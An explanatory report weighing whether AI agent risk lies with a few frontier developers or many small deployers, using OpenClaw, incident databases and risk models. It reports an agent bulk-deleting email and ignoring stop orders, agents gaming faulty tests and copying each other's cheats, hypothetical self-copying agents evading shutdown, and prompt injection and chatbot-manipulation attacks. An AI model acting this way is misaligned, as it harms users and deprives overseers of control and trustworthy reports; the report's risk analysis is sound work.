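# AI harm from many careless small deployers: where the risk lies and what reduces it

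## What a small deployer is and how a personal AI agent works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending email or running code, with little step-by-step instruction. A few companies train the most capable models. Far more people run agents that use these models, because they need only a computer and an account with a company that sells access to a model. Some of these people take little care. Does the risk of harm from agents lie mainly with the few companies that build the models, or is it spread across the many people who run the agents?

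A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and frontier developers are the few that train the most capable ones. An agent's deployer is whoever starts it and decides what it may do. This definition is wider than the one in the European Union's AI Act, which excludes purely personal use. A small deployer is an individual or small firm that runs agents without safety or security staff. Small deployers make up the long tail, the very large number of people who each run a few agents. The long tail excludes the few organisations that run agents in large numbers.

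### The parts of a self-run agent

The best-known way to run a personal agent is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent framework. An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and accounts so the model can act. OpenClaw doesn't include a model. The deployer installs it on a home computer or a rented machine, picks a model, and talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app.

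The central program, called the gateway, runs all the time and handles the conversations, the tools, the schedule and the web page from which the deployer controls everything, according to the unofficial guide *Core Concepts*. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* shows that the gateway also holds the credentials, which are the keys and passwords to the deployer's accounts. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but OpenClaw's *Security* lists an exception for container images, which are ready-packed copies of the software. Some deployers have an exposed installation, meaning that they have left their control page open to the public internet.

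*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent would handle a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The gateway first checks that the sender is allowed to message the agent. The framework then combines the agent's standing instructions, relevant memories, descriptions of the available tools and the sender's request into one long text, and sends it to the model, usually over the internet. The model replies with a request to use a tool, here a weather service. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches its step limit. Unless the deployer has switched on approvals, no human has to do anything after the first message.

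Much of that long text comes from plain files that anyone can open and edit. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, tone and boundaries. A deployer can add a rule that the agent must never buy anything without approval, but *Core Concepts* describes such a rule as "an instruction the model usually follows, not an enforced control". The agent can also rewrite the file. Memory works in a similar way. The agent keeps daily notes, a nightly job copies lasting facts from them into a long-term file, and the framework feeds that file to the model at the start of each session.

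An AI agent can lose a written instruction while it works, as Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found in February 2026 (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the framework had to condense the conversation to fit the model's limits, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting email in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

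This kind of agent also acts when nobody has messaged it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, OpenClaw creates a job called "Proactive check" when it is first set up. The job wakes the agent every 30 minutes unless the model supplier's settings call for a different interval. Each time, the model receives a short prompt, checks whether anything needs attention, and either acts on it or stays silent. (Older guides describe a "heartbeat" with its own file, HEARTBEAT.md, which current versions no longer read.)

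Add-ons called skills extend what the agent can do. A skill is a folder with written instructions for a task and sometimes extra programs. Deployers download skills from public marketplaces such as ClawHub, and Pirch and colleagues put the total across marketplaces at over a million. They also explain that the model chooses which tools to use as it works, rather than following a fixed sequence, so one skill can lead to different actions with a different model or conversation. Reading a skill before installing it is sensible but won't tell the deployer exactly what the agent will do.

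The agent also uses tools and accounts, including email, a calendar, files, a web browser and the computer's command line. How safely it uses them depends heavily on the default settings. OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits the damage they can do, but by default the sandbox is off and the agent can run commands without asking first. The defaults are much stricter about who may address the agent, and on most messaging channels an unknown person who writes to it gets a pairing code instead of an answer. A fresh installation is therefore fairly well protected against strangers who give it orders directly, but hardly protected against the agent's own mistakes. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, brought stronger sandboxing and approval controls. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, concludes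 that the framework can now address many of the earlier security concerns, though not necessarily with its default settings.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

The chain from training a model to harming a stranger involves up to six parties, and one company may be more than one of them. A control point is any place in this chain where somebody can prevent, stop or repair harm.

The developer shapes the model's general behaviour, such as how readily it deletes things when an instruction is vague. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model passes to every agent built on it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail together because they share a flaw. Ten thousand deployers may therefore all be exposed to a single company's error. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained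 parameters anyone can download and run, cannot see what happens after release or take the model back.

The model supplier is the company that sells access to the model over the internet, and is often the model's developer. On every turn of the loop, it receives the agent's instructions, long-term memory and the results of earlier actions. It can refuse a request or close an account, but it doesn't carry out the actions, and it lacks the background that would make a bad one obvious. For example, a request to email forty people looks much the same whether or not they should receive the email.

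OpenClaw's maintainers choose the default settings, which probably matter most for the people least able to change them. They can also fix bugs, but because the software runs on other people's machines, a fix helps only those who install it. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 catalogued security flaws since the release, five of them critical. A marketplace can inspect the skills people upload and remove the bad ones, but it has no control over what the model does with a skill once it is on someone's computer. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. A hosting company is involved only if the deployer rents a machine instead of running the agent on a computer at home. The company knows who pays the bill and can switch the machine off.

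The deployer chooses the model, accounts, skills and permissions, can read the full log of what the agent did, and is the only one who knows what it was supposed to do. This is the strongest position in the chain, but only if the deployer understands the settings and reads the log, and agents appeal to people largely because they can stop checking. A stranger affected by the agent sees only the result, perhaps an odd email or a missing record. They often can't tell who runs the agent or which model it uses, so they don't know whom to ask to stop it.

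### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

People were running agents at home well before OpenClaw. Auto-GPT, which appeared in spring 2023, let a language model pursue a goal with tools and little supervision, and was among the first such programs to attract wide attention. Within weeks, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web and posted some menacing tweets, but achieved nothing else because the models of the time lost track of their task too easily. Models have since become better at using tools and can take in much longer texts, so agents can keep working on a task for many more steps. The tools have changed too. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, tracked downloads of publicly available agent tools and found that those that change something in the world, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of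 use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as a small program for relaying WhatsApp messages. It was first called Warelay, as Willison established from the project's version history. It became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. The change to Moltbot came from trademark pressure, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. By then the program was very popular. Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents, according to *Agents Unleashed*, and dozens of similar programs followed. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists thirty, a few of them small enough to run on old phones or cheap microcontrollers. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand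 the project to an independent foundation. AI Engineer's *Vincent Koc* identifies Koc as chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation.

The published figures fit a user base for OpenClaw anywhere from the hundreds of thousands to the low millions, and nothing published narrows that range much further. On GitHub, the site that hosts its code, OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by 15 February 2026 and more than 360,000 by May, which made it the sixth most-starred project there. But a star is a bookmark that takes one click to add. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) gives the largest figure, but the 4.7 million are downloads in a single week, not people. OpenClaw put out 106 releases in 230 days, so one user who kept up to date could account for dozens of downloads over that period. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5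 million registered agents within a week of its launch, but one person can register any number of them.

Franzen reports that enthusiasm for OpenClaw has also cooled substantially since a peak in March 2026, and version 2.0 is aimed more at teams and companies than at lone hobbyists. Meanwhile, large companies have built their own agents. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, openly modelled on OpenClaw down to a nearly identical SOUL.md file. It drew over 500,000 users in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). More than 250,000 people were using it every day, either in its own app or through WhatsApp. Muse users are still deployers, because they decide what the agent may access. But Meta provides the agent as a finished service, so it holds several control points that OpenClaw leaves with separate parties.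 If apps like this keep spreading, the typical small deployer will be someone using a phone rather than a hobbyist with a Mac Mini.

### Careless and malicious deployers

A careless deployer means no harm but fails to take reasonable precautions. For example, the treasurer of a sports club might connect an agent to the club's mailbox, tell it to chase up unpaid fees, and leave it unattended overnight. The agent then sends every member a list of who owes what. A malicious deployer intends the harm, like a fraudster whose agent writes to pensioners in the name of their bank. Both might use the same model, framework and email tool. Malicious use can be large in scale. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an apparently unskilled Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks.

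Who gets hurt matters just as much. The club's members are third parties, who didn't choose the agent and could have done nothing to protect themselves. A translator who lets an agent clear duplicates off her hard disk and loses two years of her own invoices is a harmed deployer, as Yue was, and has strong reason to be more careful next time. The treasurer has less reason, because most of the damage fell on other people.

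Li and colleagues use "harmful misoperation" for harm that needs no attacker, in which the agent turns a vague or half-understood goal into an irreversible action the user never intended. Stein similarly separates misuse from mistakes and misalignment. Harm in either category doesn't show that the deployer was careless, since a model can also blunder when its deployer took every sensible precaution. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, would not run such an agent without a virtual machine and a strict firewall around it, but thinks "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop". Those people are mostly accepting the settings they were given, so if leaving the sandbox off is careless, whoever chose that default is partly responsible.

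An incident can also involve both a malicious attacker and a deployer who was only careless. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker may hide instructions in a web page or an email so that the agent, on reading them, forwards its deployer's private files. The leaked files may belong to a client who has never heard of OpenClaw. Prompt injection works best on agents whose deployers gave them wide access and no supervision.

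## The arguments for locating the risk with a few developers or with many deployers

Someone who believes that AI risk lies with a few companies may mean that those companies set off most accidents, that they would cause the worst ones, or that they are best placed to prevent accidents, whoever sets them off. One of these beliefs can be true while another is false, though people easily confuse them. When a sports club's agent emails every member a list of who owes what, the club's treasurer has set off the harm, but the developer might have prevented it by training the model to ask before sending personal details to a whole mailing list. Even if clubs have thousands of accidents like this, the worst accident of the decade could start in a frontier developer's laboratory.

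Each belief needs its own evidence. Records of past incidents help show who sets off harm, although they have large gaps. They are much less useful for judging the worst harms because no agent has yet caused a catastrophe, so most of the disagreement about severity rests on models and thought experiments. Who can best prevent harm depends on who controls what and whether they have any reason to use that control.

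### Adding up the harm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four things people mean by "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequences. The last of these makes it possible to compare a few large accidents with many small ones. In her example, a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice, and wrong advice costs $500,000 on average in liability claims, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. With several groups of actors, the calculation becomes a sum:

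expected harm = sum over groups of (number of actors) × (chance that each has an accident) × (size of the harm)

Here is how that works with invented figures, in arbitrary units of harm:

| Group | Actors | Yearly chance for each | Size of the harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Deployers, small accidents | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
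| Deployers, severe accidents | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

In the first two rows, the developers account for five-sixths of the expected harm, even though they have one accident every twenty years on average and the deployers have about 10,000 a year. The ranking reverses in the third row, where each deployer also has a one-in-ten-million chance of a severe accident. This raises the deployers' total to 110,000, more than twice the developers'. The two totals are equal when that chance is one in 25 million.

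No incident record could reliably measure a chance that small. If each deployer had a one in ten million chance of a severe accident each year, a million deployers would have about one per decade, and more than a third of decades would pass without any. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance was below one in 25 million would take about 75 years of records from a million deployers, with no severe accidents. A few years without a severe accident therefore don't show that small deployers can do only small harm, nor do thousands of small accidents show that a large one is coming. The risk depends on whether a small deployer's agent has any way to do harm on that scale.

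If each of n actors independently has a chance p of a severe accident, the chance that all of them avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On the invented figures, that is about 5% a year for the five developers and 9.5% for the million deployers. With ten million deployers, each no more careless than before, it would be 63%.

This formula assumes that accidents are independent, so that one deployer's accident doesn't change the chance of another's. Common-cause failure breaks that assumption. Suppose a million deployers each have an independent 1% chance of a small accident each year. They will have about 10,000 accidents a year, and the total will almost always be within 300 of that. Now suppose instead that all their agents share a hidden fault, which has a 1% chance of surfacing in any given year and causes an accident for every deployer when it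 does. Each deployer still has a 1% chance of an accident, and the expected harm is still that of 10,000 accidents a year. But on average, 99 years in a hundred will have no accidents and one will have a million.

The chance of at least one accident has fallen from near certainty to 1%, and an incident database would look reassuringly empty. But the world is probably less safe, because a million accidents at once would likely do more damage than a million spread over a century. The victims would all need the same banks, support lines and technicians in the same week.

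A shared fault also makes it hard to decide which row of the table the harm belongs in. A million deployers triggered the harm, but one developer's mistake contributed to every case. The formula can't settle this, because somebody has to choose the groups before doing the sum.

### The case for a few developers

The idea that governments should concentrate on the strongest models was well established before personal agents worked properly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treated these models as a matter of public safety. ChaosGPT appeared the same year, when agents run by amateurs could still do very little.

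One argument for locating the risk with a few developers is that computing power is scarce. According to Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips, and the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising. Anyone who wants to monitor the frontier therefore has only a few developers to watch. But the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, noted that small teams with far fewer resources follow close behind the large organisations. She concluded that a very large number of people might become able to build unsafe general AI before anyone can build a safe version.

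Careless deployers don't have to wait for training costs to fall, because they can rent a frontier model as soon as the supplier puts it on sale. Scarce computing power limits who can build a strong model, but it doesn't stop a deployer from giving one the wrong permissions. It does let the supplier cut that deployer off, unless the model is open-weight.

Another argument for locating the risk with a few developers is that the worst harms need the strongest capabilities, which frontier developers have first. They may run a model internally for months before anyone outside can examine it. Skilled, well-resourced groups can still make serious mistakes, including some that a hobbyist could not make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had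 wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

But the harm an agent can do also depends on what it has access to. A mediocre model with access to a payroll system can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only chat. This gives limited support to locating the risk with many small deployers, because most of them don't have access to anything large. Their agents can reach one household's email, one firm's customer list, or perhaps one bank account. The exceptions, such as a two-person company that looks after the computers of fifty dental practices, deserve more attention than the average small deployer.

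The best argument for focusing on developers is that they are well placed to prevent harm, because one change to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it.

In the table above, a developer who halved the deployers' small accidents with a single change would prevent 5,000 units of harm a year. Preventing as much by persuasion would require making half a million careless people perfectly careful. The weakness of this argument is that a model often lacks the background to recognise a harmful email, and people will replace a model that asks about every email.

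Experts mostly agree with the developers' critics on this point. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 who is responsible for dealing with AI risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others wrote, and can change their ratings in the next round. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

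Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. Members of the public and others affected by AI received 2 or 3 on most risks, and users received at most 3. Yet the experts judged these last two groups the most vulnerable. One panellist compared developers to social media platforms, which don't write the misinformation but are "the best point of intervention".

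The ratings are better evidence on prevention than on the other two questions. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of whether an actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the means, and how far it causes the harm, so a developer can score a 5 for a harm that somebody else sets off. They also argue that action by deployers or users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. They mean risks such as cyberattacks and misaligned models, where the model itself makes the harm possible. The argument is much weaker for a deleted inbox. They add that developers have a poor incentive to act, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit.

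### The case for many deployers

Bostrom gives the best-known argument for worrying about large numbers of people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

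Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person in that world could easily destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people would each destroy a city. The danger is the product of ease and destructiveness, so a technology must make it either extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm.

But the example requires people who want to destroy cities, and careless deployers don't want that. Another of Bostrom's categories, Type-2b, fits them better. It covers vulnerabilities in which a great many ordinary people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. He illustrates it with a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. The treasurer has this kind of incentive, since the agent saves him an evening's work and other people bear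 most of the harm when it goes wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making small actors more dangerous. People often make this claim about guns, germs and computer hacking, but he has yet to see a data series that supports it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared the theoretical lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. An AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about the same lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. One reader replied that a thief doesn't pay what the weapon cost to build. Someone who rents a frontier model doesn't pay the full cost of building it either, and the attacker who broke into 600 security devices had no large team. But that was a single, deliberate attack in which nobody died, so Hanson's demand for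 data is still fair.

Another argument is that large numbers of actors can cause harm even when they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens whenever one member overestimates its value enough to make the estimate positive, even if all the others decide against it.

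In their model, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one person wrongly sees a benefit. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

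The curse applies to AI agents only where one deployer's decision is enough to harm everybody. Releasing an agent that copies itself might meet that condition, but connecting one to a club's mailbox doesn't. The model also assumes that deployers make errors independently. If a million deployers all read the same enthusiastic posts and accept the same defaults, their decisions are more like one person's guess. The chance that any of them goes wrong is then closer to 16% than to certainty, but they would all make the same mistake.

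*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that *The Unilateralist's Curse* also assumes people act naively on their own estimates. A rational person would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else has acted, and that everyone else's restraint is a sign of danger. In a group of fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time, a rational member with a favourable impression would act on it only about 15% of the time. This is a good argument about careful people, but it applies much less to careless ones, who are careless partly because they don't ask why others have held back.

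Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people defer more to the group, but this remedy has critics too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly support it. A rule strict enough to have stopped Austin might also have stopped many useful inventions.

Many agents together may also be able to do things that no single agent can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of more limited agents. One agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth divide up the work and write the report. The whole system would go untested because nobody had built it as one, and there might be no clear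 moment at which it arrived. Responsibility would be hard to trace because so many people had contributed.

Tomašev and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about a future network, and they note that its agents may be copies of a single model. If so, the developer of that model regains much of its influence. Sharing a model would also weaken the protection Tomašev and colleagues propose, which combines market rules, safeguards in each agent, monitoring and regulation so that one layer catches what another misses. This works well only if the layers fail for largely different reasons, which would not be the case if the agents and their monitors were built on the same model.

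The large number of actors also affects which kinds of prevention can last. Toner argues against nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands indefinitely. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, real nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, but even these have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

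Toner would instead strengthen society's defences during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general spread. She is writing about deliberate misuse and says her argument doesn't extend to AI systems that escape human control, but it carries over fairly well to careless use. Even if some people can't be kept away from capable agents, banks can make payments easier to reverse and email providers can keep deleted messages for longer. Toner accepts that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly.

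### Three routes from small accidents to catastrophe

Most single accidents that a careless deployer can cause are small. The argument for locating the risk with many deployers therefore depends heavily on whether small accidents can turn into something much larger.

Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI does irreversible damage in an abrupt event, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock, which a healthy society would have survived, causes a collapse. The disruptions also make one another worse. For instance, fraud might make people distrust email, which would make it harder to warn them about the next fraud.

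She mentions critical thresholds but leaves setting them to other work, and without a threshold it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one with frequent but minor problems. The comparison with global warming helps here, because carbon dioxide does so much harm by staying in the atmosphere, where each year's emissions add to the last. Most agent accidents don't last in that way, because somebody restores the files, apologises to the members and changes a password. Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it, or if they can't repair it at all, as with a leaked medical record.

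Harm that accumulates doesn't necessarily come from small deployers, either. Kasirzadeh's list of disruptions includes manipulation, mass surveillance and lost jobs, and a few large companies or governments could cause much of that on their own.

**Common-cause failure.** *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical disaster in July 2028 that begins with a minor bug at one major internet provider. Companies' agents respond by starting servers at other cloud firms, where agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Other companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Cloud-connected cars pull over and block ambulances. Millions of small investors have told their agents to exploit unusual price movements, and markets swing wildly. Hundreds of people die, although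 each agent has done what its owner wanted.

The story is fiction, and it depends on a long chain of events, any of which a sensible engineer might interrupt. But it shows how the risk can come from both the few and the many. One company's bug is the trigger, large organisations' agents do most of the damage, and small investors make it worse only because millions of them react to the same signal. No individual investor could have changed the outcome by being more careful.

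How quickly such a failure ends depends on where the shared fault is. If it is in a model that one supplier hosts, the supplier can switch everyone back to an older version at once. Nobody can do that for software on a million home computers. The Mirai attacks of 2016, which used home devices with factory-set passwords, relied on this second kind of fault. OpenClaw agents can have both kinds.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about who can act. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can control the whole system. When several organisations share a platform, each depends on common rules. On the open internet there is no central authority, and whoever deployed an agent can't apply the controls themselves. The researchers assume that at least one of the agents belongs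 to an organisation, so they don't directly analyse what happens when two hobbyists' agents interact.

If an agent could copy itself, one careless deployer would be enough to start a spreading population of agents. An agent like OpenClaw could in principle do this without copying a model, by copying its personality and memory files to a rented server and starting the framework there. If its deployer wasn't paying attention, nobody might notice. Copies that were better at finding money and avoiding shutdown would survive longer and make more copies, so the population could become harder to remove over time even if no one had designed it that way.

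There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon on a large scale. The copies need a capable model, which costs money, and a supplier that spots them can close their accounts. Websites have many defences against automated sign-ups. Agents built on the leading models tend to ask permission before doing anything drastic, and early attempts would probably fail visibly enough for people to learn from them. These obstacles weaken as open-weight models improve, because an agent that runs on its own copy of a model has no supplier to cut it off. Even then, the most likely harms resemble those of computer viruses, such as fraud, spam and stolen computing time. These would be expensive but would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

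Bad behaviour can also spread between agents without any agent copying itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

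Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams that could read a record of one another's earlier work. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

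To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Where the planted honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12% in that later round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

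The cheating didn't reliably carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This is mildly reassuring about agents such as OpenClaw, whose memories are also written notes, although Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

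The results also give both sides of the argument some support. Developers clearly matter, because models behaved very differently under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in OpenAI's older gpt-4.1. (Vaid notes that another team, in a different setting, found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than one of OpenAI's.) But a developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have found the 7% rate and not the 94% rate.

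Cheating also depended heavily on whoever kept the shared record. An honest agent's warning held cheating to 20% if the cheat hadn't been marked as accepted in the record, but with the same warning cheating was 82% if it had. Small deployers' agents rarely work in teams like Vaid's, but they do read public code, download skills from marketplaces and meet on networks such as Moltbook. The people who run those platforms decide what to approve, what to remove and how quickly to warn everyone else.

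## What incident records show about who deployed the AI

Most of the published evidence on who sets off AI accidents comes from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on news reports. None has investigators like those who examine plane crashes, so an entry usually contains only what a journalist found out.

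### How cases get in and who counts as a deployer

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors decide what to do with it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 reports. Incident numbers have since passed 1,800.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules the database's editors follow. A report is a source, such as a news article, and an incident is the event it describes, so fifty articles about one accident count as one incident. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects the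 fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. The same rule presumably excludes an agent that drafts a disastrous email and then stops to ask for approval, so the database can't show how often safeguards work. The editors also record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

AIAAIC also takes public submissions, and it draws on the general and trade press. The OECD monitor instead groups news articles into clusters, and it covers hazards as well as incidents. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, such as injury or property damage.

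The collections differ on who counts as a deployer. Atherton and McGregor use the word for whoever selected, ran, authorised or intentionally used the AI, and their examples include employers, schools, private users and attackers. When Turri and Dzombak compared the collections in *Why We Need to Know More*, AIAAIC had a single "Operator(s)" field, while the AI Incident Database separated the developer from the party responsible for the system. The OECD's definition of an incident covers the development, use or malfunction of AI, whoever is involved.

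Researchers who use these records sometimes add their own definition of a deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower definition in the European Union's AI Act, which leaves out personal use. The choice of definition can change who appears responsible. In April 2026, for example, hackers talked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers, but *Whose Risks Count?* lists only Meta.

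The difference is even larger for agents that people run at home. The AI Incident Database lists Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her email, as a deployer, but under the European definition her accident probably has no deployer. A translator who lets an agent sort her invoices is a deployer under that definition, but not when the same agent sorts her holiday photographs.

### Nine thousand incidents and five companies

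Allmendinger and colleagues combined all three collections and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record with the articles it cites and labelled who provided the AI, who deployed it and whom it harmed. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels closely matched a human coder's.

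They wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI goes on to cause. They therefore needed companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator to which listed companies must report their main risks. Most of the incidents dropped out at this step:

| Incidents | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| No SEC-registered company involved | 6,771 | 75% |
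| Registered company involved, but without filings both before and after | 329 | 4% |
| Matched to filings | 1,901 | 21% |
| Total | 9,001 | 100% |

Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, which include only those involving a listed company. This figure and the 75% in the table could be quoted to support opposite views of how concentrated the risk is, but both are correct because they are shares of different totals. The five companies' 76% is about 1,445 incidents, or 16% of the 9,001. Even if all 329 incidents in the middle row also belonged to them, their share would stay just under 20%.

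That is still a share of incidents, not of harm, because a misleading AI-generated picture in Google's search results and a fatal Tesla crash each count as one incident.

The 6,771 unmatched incidents can't all be attributed to small deployers either. OpenAI, which isn't registered with the SEC, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the private companies. Many of the remaining incidents involve deliberate misuse, such as fraud and propaganda, which makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the sources don't name anyone who provided or deployed the AI, so the deployer could be one person working alone or a large fraud business.

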